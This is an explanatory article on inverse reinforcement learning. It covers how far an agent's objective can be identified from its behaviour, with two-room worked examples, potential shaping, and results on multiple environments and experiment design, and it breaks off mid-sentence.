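# Inferring Objectives and Dynamics from Observed Behaviour: Identifiability and Inductive Bias

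## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inferring an objective from behaviour means using what an agent does to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists do this when they estimate consumers' preferences from their purchases, and psychologists study how people infer one another's goals from their movements. Machine-learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning and use it, among other things, to teach machines by demonstration. In all these cases, the inference is difficult because behaviour has several causes and an observer sees only their combined effect.

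Suppose a colleague walks three blocks to a café although the office has a free coffee machine. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and draws the natural conclusion that the colleague cares a great deal about good coffee. This explains the walk by the colleague's objective. But the colleague might have no strong views on coffee and wrongly believe that the machine is broken. The cause is then their world model, meaning an agent's representation of how the world works. Or they might have taken up the habit before the office had a machine and never reconsidered it. In that case the cause is their planner, the rule, rational or not, that turns an objective into action. A planner can even take the observer into account, as when a house buyer feigns indifference to get a better price.

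People routinely separate these causes by making assumptions. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed participants animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, the student passes a Korean food truck, walks round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food, which no truck was selling that day, and that he had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They could infer both a desire and a false belief from one short walk because they assumed he was walking efficiently towards something he wanted. If he had been out for a stroll, the same path would have revealed nothing about his taste in food.

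### A two-state environment

The smallest useful case has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here every probability is 0 or 1. The states, actions and dynamics together make up the *environment*.

An *objective*, or *reward function*, assigns each combination of state and action a number that measures how good it is for the agent. Suppose this agent receives 1 for every step it begins in B and 0 for every step it begins in A, whichever button it presses. It values the sum of its rewards over time, but later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one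 step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to press "move" in A and "stay" in B. We can check this with the *value function*, which is the total discounted reward the agent expects from each state onward. An agent that stays in B forever gets 1 now and then 0.9 times the same total, so V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(B), which gives V(B) = 10. From A it gets nothing now and is in B one step later, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pressing "stay" once in A would delay its arrival in B by one step and cut the total from 9 to 8.1.

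Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a *planner* as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. In their account, the planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The calculation above used a perfectly rational planner. To infer the reward from the policy instead, an observer must assume a planner, and this assumption is the observer's *behavioural model*.

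### Three inference problems

With the planner fixed, an objective, a set of dynamics and a policy remain, and each pair of them gives some purchase on the one left over. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, lay out the resulting problems side by side:

- Planning goes from objective and dynamics to policy. In the two rooms, the observer knows that the agent likes B and what the buttons do, and works out which buttons it will press.
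- Inverse reinforcement learning goes from policy and dynamics to objective. The observer sees the agent press "move" in A and "stay" in B, knows what the buttons do, and asks what it likes.
- The remaining problem goes from policy and objective to dynamics. The observer knows that the agent likes B, sees it press "move" in A, and concludes that it expects "move" to be the better way of getting there.

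Infants who know any two of the environment, the action and the goal appear able to infer what the third is likely to be. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which babies of six to twelve months made these inferences while watching simple shapes move around obstacles.

The objective, the dynamics and a rational planner together determine the value of every action, so planning leaves open only how to break ties. In the two backward problems, the known quantities are not guaranteed to determine the answer this fully.

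### Explanations that fit equally well

The agent that presses "move" in A and "stay" in B could be maximising either of two rewards. The *place reward*, defined above, pays 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. The *act reward* pays 1 for pressing "move" in A, 1 for pressing "stay" in B, and 0 for the other two choices. An agent with the act reward values pressing particular buttons in particular rooms, not being in B. The columns headed "total" give the discounted sum of rewards that each action leads to if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

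| State | Action | Next state | Place reward | Total | Act reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | move | A | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9 |

Under both rewards, "move" is the better action in A and "stay" is the better action in B. The two explanations are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict the same observed behaviour. Other explanations fit too. An agent that likes A but believes that "stay" changes rooms and "move" does not would press the same buttons, as long as it never corrected its mistake. An agent that likes A and understands the buttons, but always picks the worst option, would also press them.

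An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if such data narrow it to a set with more than one member. Both definitions depend on the kind of data and the behavioural model, so an objective that is not identifiable from one kind of observation may be identifiable from another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain partial identifiability informally by saying that there can be many reasons for doing the same thing. They note that under most behavioural models in use, several reward functions fit any given policy, and that the set of such functions is large even for a rational agent in a known environment.

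An observer may also be ignorant simply because it has too little data. Suppose the agent is less predictable than the one above, and the observer has seen it in A ten times and watched it choose "move" seven times. The true probability of "move" could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. Ten thousand visits would give a precise estimate. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, formalise this by counting. The share of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the policy, and the share of those actions that lead to a given next state converges to the dynamics, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action there. A perfectly rational agent in the two rooms would move to B once and stay there, so Cao and colleagues study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such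 an agent takes better actions more often but rules none out.

Someone who watched such an agent forever would know its policy and the dynamics exactly, but not its reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an alternative reward that always explains the behaviour. When the randomness bonus has a weight of one, this reward is the logarithm of the probability with which the agent already takes each action, and an agent given it will behave exactly as before. The reward only restates the behaviour, but nothing the agent does in that environment could rule it out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the failure to the model rather than to any particular estimator. A better algorithm or a longer recording can make up for a shortage of data, but the true reward and this alternative would still explain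 the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that an observer who can already predict every action perfectly has nothing left to learn from watching.

It can be hard to tell which kind of ignorance one faces, because the observer's description of the environment may be incomplete. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that, in studies of how people travel, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of usable transport. More travel diaries from the same people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, though a record of who has small children might.

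### Inductive bias

Observers and learning algorithms nevertheless settle on an explanation. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one explanation to another when both fit the data equally well. It may be an explicit rule, such as "choose the simplest", or a side effect of how the learner represents its hypotheses and searches among them.

A learner needs an inductive bias to predict behaviour it has not observed. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons in each of ten rooms and always presses the same button in a given room. An observer has seen its choice in seven of them. Eight policies fit these observations, one for each combination of choices in the other three rooms. In any one of those three rooms, four of the policies press the left button and four press the right. A learner that weights all eight equally has no reason to predict left over right, however long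 it watches the first seven rooms. The same argument applies to any unseen case, however much data the learner has about other cases. Such results are called "no free lunch" results. Learning is still possible, because a learner whose bias happens to suit the world will predict well, but the observations it already has cannot show that its bias is suitable.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that the usual way to choose among hypotheses that fit the same behaviour is to favour simple ones, but they argue that this fails when the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

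### Where the question came from

One early mathematical statement of the question came from control engineering. An optimal controller is a device, such as an autopilot, that steers a system so as to minimise a stated cost. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the costs that a given controller minimises. For linear systems with quadratic costs, he found that a stable controller is optimal for some cost only if it meets a specific condition at every frequency. So under those restrictions, the assumption that a controller is optimal can be false. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what criterion human operators optimise, if they perform optimally. Their data were inconclusive, but they saw that the restrictions matter because any control system, even an unstable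 one, can be called optimal if the cost can be chosen freely.

Economists already had their own version of this idea, called revealed preference, which holds that a person's choices show what they want. From the 1970s they extended it to choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this work from Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to John Rust's 1987 model of sequences of choices. People in seemingly identical situations choose differently, which a model of perfect optimisers cannot explain. Rust proposed that each person also responds to private circumstances that the analyst does not see, so someone who always takes the best option appears to choose at random. Under a standard assumption about how those circumstances vary, the resulting choice probabilities are identical to those of an entropy-regularised agent,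 which likes randomness.

In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 and already recognised that it had no unique answer. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which he wrote with Andrew Ng, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell called the size of this set "degeneracy". A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to it, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose within the set, they proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. These heuristics are an inductive bias in the sense above.

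### When the true objective matters

For some purposes, any member of the set will do. A machine that only has to reproduce an agent's behaviour in the same environment needs only the agent's policy. It can copy the policy directly, or infer some reward and plan with it. Skalse and Abate observe that preferences inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the machine imitate. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Such a gain is possible even if the model's penalty for a hill does not equal any traveller's actual dislike of hills.

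A copy of the old policy may not predict what an agent does when conditions change. In the two-room example, suppose we rewire the buttons in A so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A, and we tell the agent. An agent with the place reward will switch to "stay", because that now leads to B, while an agent with the act reward will keep pressing "move". The copied policy also presses "move", so it predicts only the second agent correctly, though nothing in the old data distinguished the two.

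The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. Econometric models of the time summarised how people had behaved. But people choose their behaviour in response to the rules they live under, so a model fitted under the old rules fails when the government needs to predict the effect of new ones. This is the *Lucas critique*. Cao and colleagues conclude from it that finding some reward that fits the observed policy is often not enough, and that a valid forecast in a new environment requires the agent's actual reward.

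Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences from behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They found that lowering taxes on new cars and raising them on petrol could leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. A plain summary of past behaviour can also support some predictions if a tax has changed often enough, but otherwise the forecast depends on having recovered the right preferences from among those that fit the observed behaviour.

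How much the choice of reward matters depends on what changes. If the agent in the two rooms became less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would still press "move" in A and "stay" in B under either the place reward or the act reward, so an observer who had picked the wrong one would still predict its behaviour correctly.

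## How many objectives fit a rational agent in a known environment?

The place reward and the act reward are only two of the rewards that fit the agent in the two rooms. The set of all rewards that fit an agent's behaviour under a given behavioural model is called the *feasible set*. If the agent is rational, an observer who knows the environment and the discount factor can describe this set exactly. The set is always infinite, and it is larger for an agent that never makes a mistake than for one whose mistakes depend on how much reward they lose.

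### A perfectly optimal agent

Suppose the reward depends only on which room the agent is in, as Ng and Russell assumed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and is R(A) in room A and R(B) in room B. The observer sees the agent press "move" in A and "stay" in B, and knows that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the agent is in B, it collects R(B) at every step, so V(B) = 10 × R(B). From A, it collects R(A) and is in B one step later, so V(A) = R(A) + 9 × R(B).

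The policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by pressing the other button once and then returning to the policy. In A, both buttons give the same immediate reward, R(A), so only the destination matters. "Move" leads to B and "stay" leads to A, so the agent can't gain by switching as long as V(B) ≥ V(A). Substituting the two values gives R(B) ≥ R(A), and the same comparison in B gives the same condition. The behaviour therefore shows only that the agent likes B at least as much as A.

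Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes the same steps for any finite number of states. The immediate reward cancels, and what remains is a requirement that the observed action lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this in matrix form. Let P contain the probabilities of going from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let Pₐ contain the same probabilities for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

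(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the observed policy, and multiplying it by P − Pₐ compares the average value of the next states under that policy with the average under action a. With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each action the agent could have taken in each state but did not.

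If the reward is the same number c in every state, then every state has the value c/(1 − γ). All destinations are equally good, the left-hand side is zero, and every inequality holds. So every constant reward, not only a reward of zero, fits any policy in any environment. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with a constant reward may therefore do anything, including exactly what an agent that likes B would do. A method that always recognised such indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid the problem by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An indifferent agent would then press both buttons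 in both rooms, so an agent that never presses "stay" in A cannot be indifferent. They admit that this assumption is demanding.

The act reward does not satisfy Ng and Russell's assumption, because it pays differently for two buttons in the same room. If the reward may depend on the action, there are four unknown numbers, and the same comparisons give two inequalities:

- R(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 × R(A, move) + 0.9 × R(B, stay)
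- R(B, move) ≤ 1.9 × R(B, stay) − 0.9 × R(A, move)

An observer can assign any rewards to the two buttons that the agent presses. The inequalities then only set upper limits on the rewards for the other two. Giving the observed actions positive rewards and the rest zero works if the observed actions all have the same reward, as they do under the act reward. Cao and colleagues remark that any positive rewards for the observed actions would work, with zero for the rest, but this is slightly too broad. If "move" in A gave a reward of 100 and "stay" in B gave 1, the agent would do better to return to A and collect the 100 again.

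The inequalities limit how good the rejected buttons can be, but not how bad. Starting from the place reward, we can lower the reward for "stay" in A to −100, or instead lower the reward for "move" in B to −100, without changing the best policy. But an agent in A that had to press one button forever should choose "move" under the first change and "stay" under the second. Two rewards can therefore have the same best policy but different second-best policies. Skalse and colleagues note that this could matter in practice, because learning algorithms do not always find the best policy.

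An optimal agent reveals even less about states that it never enters. If the agent starts in B, it stays there, and the observer never sees what it would do in A. The reward for being in A could then be 1,000 per step, as long as the penalty for leaving B is large enough to keep the agent there. If "stay" in B gives a reward of 1, a penalty of 8,990 for pressing "move" is enough.

### An entropy-regularised agent

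For an entropy-regularised agent, the randomness bonus in each state is a weight λ times the entropy of the agent's choice there. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Let f(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total the agent expects from taking that action, so that Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The symbol E means an average over the possible next states s′, and V now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. The best policy for such an agent takes each action with probability

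π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

The relative frequency of two actions therefore depends on the gap between their totals. When λ is 1, a gap of ln 4 (about 1.39) makes the better action four times as likely. This agent's behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect optimiser's behaviour shows only which one is better.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value function. The observer knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ, so only the value function is missing. One might hope that most guesses at it would lead to a reward that no longer produces the observed behaviour. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues rules this out. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

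f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π, and v is the resulting value function.

To prove this, we substitute the reward into the definition of Q and use v as the value function. The terms in γ cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The value of a state to an entropy-regularised agent is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over its actions. For this Q, that equals v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is 0 and v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. It is the only solution, because the largest gap between any two solutions is at most γ times itself, which is possible only if the gap is zero, since γ is below 1.

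Since every reward that produces π can be rearranged into this form, the formula gives the whole feasible set. Cao and colleagues also explain the size of this set by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, which are the values v(s).

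In the two-room example, the reward has four numbers and the policy puts two constraints on them, so two can be chosen freely. Suppose the agent presses "move" in A and "stay" in B with probability 0.8 each, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table gives three of the rewards that produce this policy.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Button reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | Toll reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | Room reward: v(A) = 16.09, v(B) = 17.63 |
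|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| A | move | B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| B | move | A | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 | 1.54 |

The button reward is the act reward multiplied by 1.39 and lowered by 1.61, which gives both rooms the same value. The room reward is the place reward multiplied by 1.54. Under the toll reward, the agent receives a large penalty for entering B and a large positive reward for leaving it.

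We can check the toll reward by adding 0.9 times the value of the next state to each immediate reward. In A, the total is −1.61 + 0 = −1.61 for "stay" and −9.22 + 9 = −0.22 for "move". In B, it is 0.78 + 9 = 9.78 for "stay" and 8.39 + 0 = 8.39 for "move". The gap is 1.39 in both rooms, so the agent takes the better action four times as often as the other, or 80% of the time. Under the button reward, both states have a value of zero, so the totals equal the immediate rewards, and the gap is again 1.39. The toll reward gives less for "move" in A than for "stay", although the agent presses "move" four times as often. According to Cao and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that the agent's choices depend on the sum of immediate reward and future value, so its behaviour reveals only the sum.

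The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. Cao and colleagues expected their results to carry over to such cases with some technical care. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) has since extended results on the identifiability of rewards to a very general class of spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its model uses probability densities instead of the probabilities of individual actions. Counting free numbers no longer makes sense in a continuous state space, because v has a value at every point of a continuum.

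### Potential shaping

The three rewards in the table differ by *potential shaping*, which researchers had already studied for another purpose. Potential shaping assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. When the discounted rewards are summed over a whole sequence of steps, the term added for entering each state cancels the term subtracted for leaving it, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently.

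The toll reward is the button reward after shaping with a potential of 0 in A and −10 in B. Entering B subtracts 9 from the agent's reward, and leaving it adds 10. An agent that moves to B and straight back loses 9 now and gains 10 one step later, which is worth 9 now. An agent that stays in B gains an extra 1 at every step. Those gains are worth 10 on arrival and 9 one step earlier, so they also exactly offset the loss from entering.

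The best-known account of shaping is *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). It proves that shaping a reward does not change which policy is best under it. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result back to Porteus (1975) and add that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended it to potentials that vary over time.

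Any two rewards in Cao and colleagues' feasible set differ by a shaping term, averaged over the next states, whose potential is the difference between their value functions. For an entropy-regularised agent in a single known environment, shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left in a reward that depends on state and action. A perfectly optimal agent leaves more ambiguity. In the two rooms, changing the reward for "stay" in A from 0 to −100 preserved the optimal policy, although that change is neither shaping nor rescaling. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which concerns changes that must preserve the optimal policy whatever the dynamics are.

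### Three models of rationality compared

Skalse and Abate compare the three behavioural models that most inverse reinforcement learning methods use: the optimal agent, the entropy-regularised agent (which they call the maximal causal entropy model) and the *Boltzmann-rational* agent. The Boltzmann-rational agent calculates the total reward each action would bring if it acted optimally from then on, and chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with that total.

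An entropy-regularised agent, by contrast, accounts for its own future randomness when it plans. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if every connection works out. A perfect planner might take the connections, but a traveller who knows they sometimes make mistakes may prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution.

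Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state. In the two rooms, such a reward could be given for arriving in B, whichever button brought the agent there. This adds another kind of freedom, because the agent's choices depend only on each action's average reward over the states that might follow. Suppose that "move" in A works nine times out of ten. Giving the agent 1 more when it works and 9 less when it fails leaves the average unchanged. Rewards for steps that never happen, such as pressing "stay" in A and landing in B, can take any value. Skalse and colleagues call changes of this kind *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. In the two rooms, a reward of this form has eight numbers instead of four, but the policy of a noisy agent still provides only two.

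| Behavioural model | How fitting rewards can differ | What the behaviour determines |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every best action at least sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions best: a new value for every state, and any shortfall for every rejected action | Which actions are best in each state |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How far each action falls short of the best, and the ranking of all policies |
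| Entropy-regularised | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The gaps between the actions' totals, and the ranking of all policies |

The noisy agents reveal more because their mistakes depend on the reward. They make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so an observer can infer the size of the loss from the mistake's frequency. An agent that acts optimally 90% of the time and otherwise picks a button at random makes serious and trivial mistakes at the same rate, so an observer would learn no more from it than from an optimal agent.

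The two noisy models leave the same kind of freedom, but they can give different feasible sets for the same behaviour. In the example above, the agent is equally consistent in both rooms, and the two sets happen to be the same. If it chose "stay" in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, no reward that depends only on state and action would fit its behaviour under both models.

### Which differences change predictions?

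Some rewards in the feasible set differ only in scale or by a constant. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational*. They prove that multiplying a state-based reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because it exists only when the observed behaviour cannot distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

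Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the behaviour of an entropy-regularised agent with a known λ. Doubling the rewards in the table while keeping λ at 1 would make the agent take the better action about 94% of the time instead of 80%. To keep the behaviour the same, λ would have to double as well. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the behaviour unchanged. This accounts for one of the n free numbers, because raising v by the same amount in every state raises every reward equally. In the two rooms, the only free number that can affect a prediction is the difference between v(B) and v(A).

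Even this difference doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. The button, toll and room rewards therefore rank policies the same way in the two rooms. A reward inferred from an optimal agent is not guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, but it still gives the right best policy.

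The three rewards lead to different behaviour if we again rewire the buttons in A so that "stay" leads to B and "move" does not. As with the act and place rewards, the agent with the button reward still presses "move" in A 80% of the time, while the agent with the room reward now presses "stay" 80% of the time. The agent with the toll reward presses "move" in A less than once in 100,000 times, because it would lose 9.22 and remain in A. It also leaves B about 95% of the time, up from 20%, although the buttons there are unchanged. It now loses only 1.61 by entering B and still gains 8.39 by leaving, so going back and forth yields a net gain.

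These predictions differ, even though shaping is supposed to leave optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, because the toll reward attaches its charge to pressing "move" in A. If the charge had applied to entering B by any button, the agent would have behaved under the new wiring exactly as it does with the button reward. But under the old wiring, pressing "move" in A and going from A to B were the same event, so the old behaviour contains no evidence about which of them carried the charge.

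Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, any action whose consequences have changed in a given state can be assigned any average reward under the new dynamics by some reward function that still fits all the old behaviour. The reward function has a separate value for each possible next state, and these values have to satisfy only two equations, one for the old average and one for the new, which always have a solution when the old and new probabilities differ. In the rewired room, "stay" now leads from A to B, which it never did before, so an observer could assign that step a reward of a million or minus a million without contradicting anything the agent has done.

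The proof fails if the reward depends only on state and action, but the button, toll and room rewards still disagree. If the reward can depend only on the room, the room reward is the only one that fits, apart from added constants, and B is worth 1.54 more per step than A. An observer can partly test this restriction. If the agent stayed in B with probability 0.6, its choices in A would imply a difference of 1.54 between the rooms and its choices in B a difference of 0.45, so no reward based on rooms alone could explain both. The behaviour in the table passes this test, but the restriction may still be false, since the button reward fits equally well.

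## Which further observations narrow the set of objectives?

The button reward and the toll reward produce the same policy in the two rooms when the discount factor is 0.9. An agent with a discount factor of 0, which considers only immediate rewards, behaves differently under the two. With the button reward, it still chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B 80% of the time. With the toll reward, "move" in A is worse than "stay" by 7.61, so the agent chooses "stay" there more than 99.9% of the time. It chooses "move" in B just as often. An observer who had picked the wrong one of these two rewards would mispredict most of this agent's choices.

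Watching the impatient agent would correct the mistake and show which of the other rewards in the feasible set is right. With λ = 1, the logarithm of the ratio of "move" to "stay" presses in A equals the gap between the totals for the two buttons. This gap is the difference in immediate reward for the impatient agent, and that difference plus 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)) for the patient agent. Subtracting the impatient agent's gap from the patient agent's therefore gives v(B) − v(A), the only free number that could affect a prediction, multiplied by 0.9. For example, if the impatient agent presses both buttons equally often, the subtraction gives 1.39 − 0, so v(B) − v(A) is 1.54 and only the room reward fits, apart from added constants.

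The choices in B give a second estimate of the same number. If the two estimates disagree, no single reward explains both agents' choices, so either the agents want different things or the behavioural model is wrong.

### When a second environment is enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two entropy-regularised agents have different discount factors or different dynamics. If the two environments differ in the right way, either no single reward explains both agents' policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

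The condition comes from the formula for the feasible set, which leaves one free value function for each agent. Both versions of the formula must give the same reward for every state and action. Ambiguity remains if we can change one agent's value function by w and the other's by w̃ and alter the reward equally in both versions:

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a.

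The tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and dynamics. Constant functions always solve these equations, so the added constant remains. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if these are the only solutions. In the two rooms, either any change of discount factor or rewiring the buttons in A meets this condition.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the condition to a test of matrix rank. With two agents and n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The test extends to any number of agents. It is simpler when two agents share an environment and differ only in patience. Their behaviour then determines the reward unless some quantity that varies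 between states has the same expected next value whichever action the agent takes.

Observing more agents does not always identify the reward. Suppose each state of the two-room environment also records whether it is sunny outside, and the buttons have no effect on the weather. We can add 5 to the reward for every sunny step without changing any choice, because the agent gets the same extra amount whatever it does. Rolland and colleagues prove that such an *exogenous* variable prevents identification from any number of agents, even if each lives in a different climate. Economic models often contain exogenous variables, such as customer demand and stock prices.

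The missing information may not be needed. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents leads to the best policy in a third environment, even if the reward is not identifiable. An observer who does not know whether the agent likes sunshine can still predict which buttons it will press in a third pair of rooms, but not where it would choose to live.

Two environments can also satisfy the condition but be too similar to be of much practical use. In the two rooms, the last step in solving for v(B) − v(A) is to divide by the difference between the discount factors. If these are 0.9 and 0.89, dividing by 0.01 multiplies the error from estimated frequencies by 100. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can also change the rank of a matrix, so the rank test may pass when the true dynamics would fail it. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a separate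 test for approximate dynamics.

Observing a single agent in a single environment can be enough to determine the reward if the agent faces a deadline. On its last step, the agent has no future to consider, so it acts like the impatient agent above. One step earlier, it also considers where its action will leave it. Cao and colleagues show when these changes in behaviour determine the reward up to a constant, assuming that the reward is the same at every step and that the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. In the two-room example, two steps are enough, although the observer has to watch the agent repeat the task many times.

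### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh study an observer who can design the agent's environments. If the agent is perfectly optimal and its reward depends only on the state, a small number of experiments can remove all of what they call experimental ambiguity, which is ambiguity that could affect behaviour in some other environment.

The procedure first finds the best state. The observer groups the states into pairs and gives the agent two actions in each state, one that stays there and one that leads to the other member of the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. Each experiment tests every pair at once, which halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the worst state. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability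 1 − α. The observer adjusts α for each state until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on that scale, the procedure takes about 27 experiments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to adjust the gambles.

The only remaining ambiguity is representational, in the units and zero point of the objective's scale. The assumption that the agent acts optimally matters more. If the agent always chose the worst option, every preference we inferred would be reversed, and we could not detect the error in any set of environments.

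Few observers have so much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh propose that an observer with a limited choice of environments always pick the one that would rule out the most rewards in the worst case. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy if the observer can run more experiments by a logarithmic factor. They tested it in simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With only one maze, even the best of 100 random designs left the estimated reward of at least one square off by more than 5.

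### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

A machine that helps people with many tasks can learn from each one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide a person's reward into a part specific to the task, such as a reward for parking the car, and a part that is the same in every task, such as the value the person places on courtesy to other drivers. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. The machine knows the task-specific part and has to infer the other.

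If the machine can choose the tasks, it can give each state one action that stays there and another that leads to a reference state. It then adds a known reward for staying and records whether the person leaves. By raising or lowering the known reward, it can find the unknown one to within ε in a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). This number does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration tests all of them. The known reward also fixes the scale of the unknown reward, so only an added constant remains undetermined.

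If the tasks arrive from outside, Amin and colleagues guarantee something weaker. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the rewards it has not ruled out, and plans with the reward at the centre. Each correction shows which half of the ellipsoid contains the true reward. The machine then encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. With d unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most

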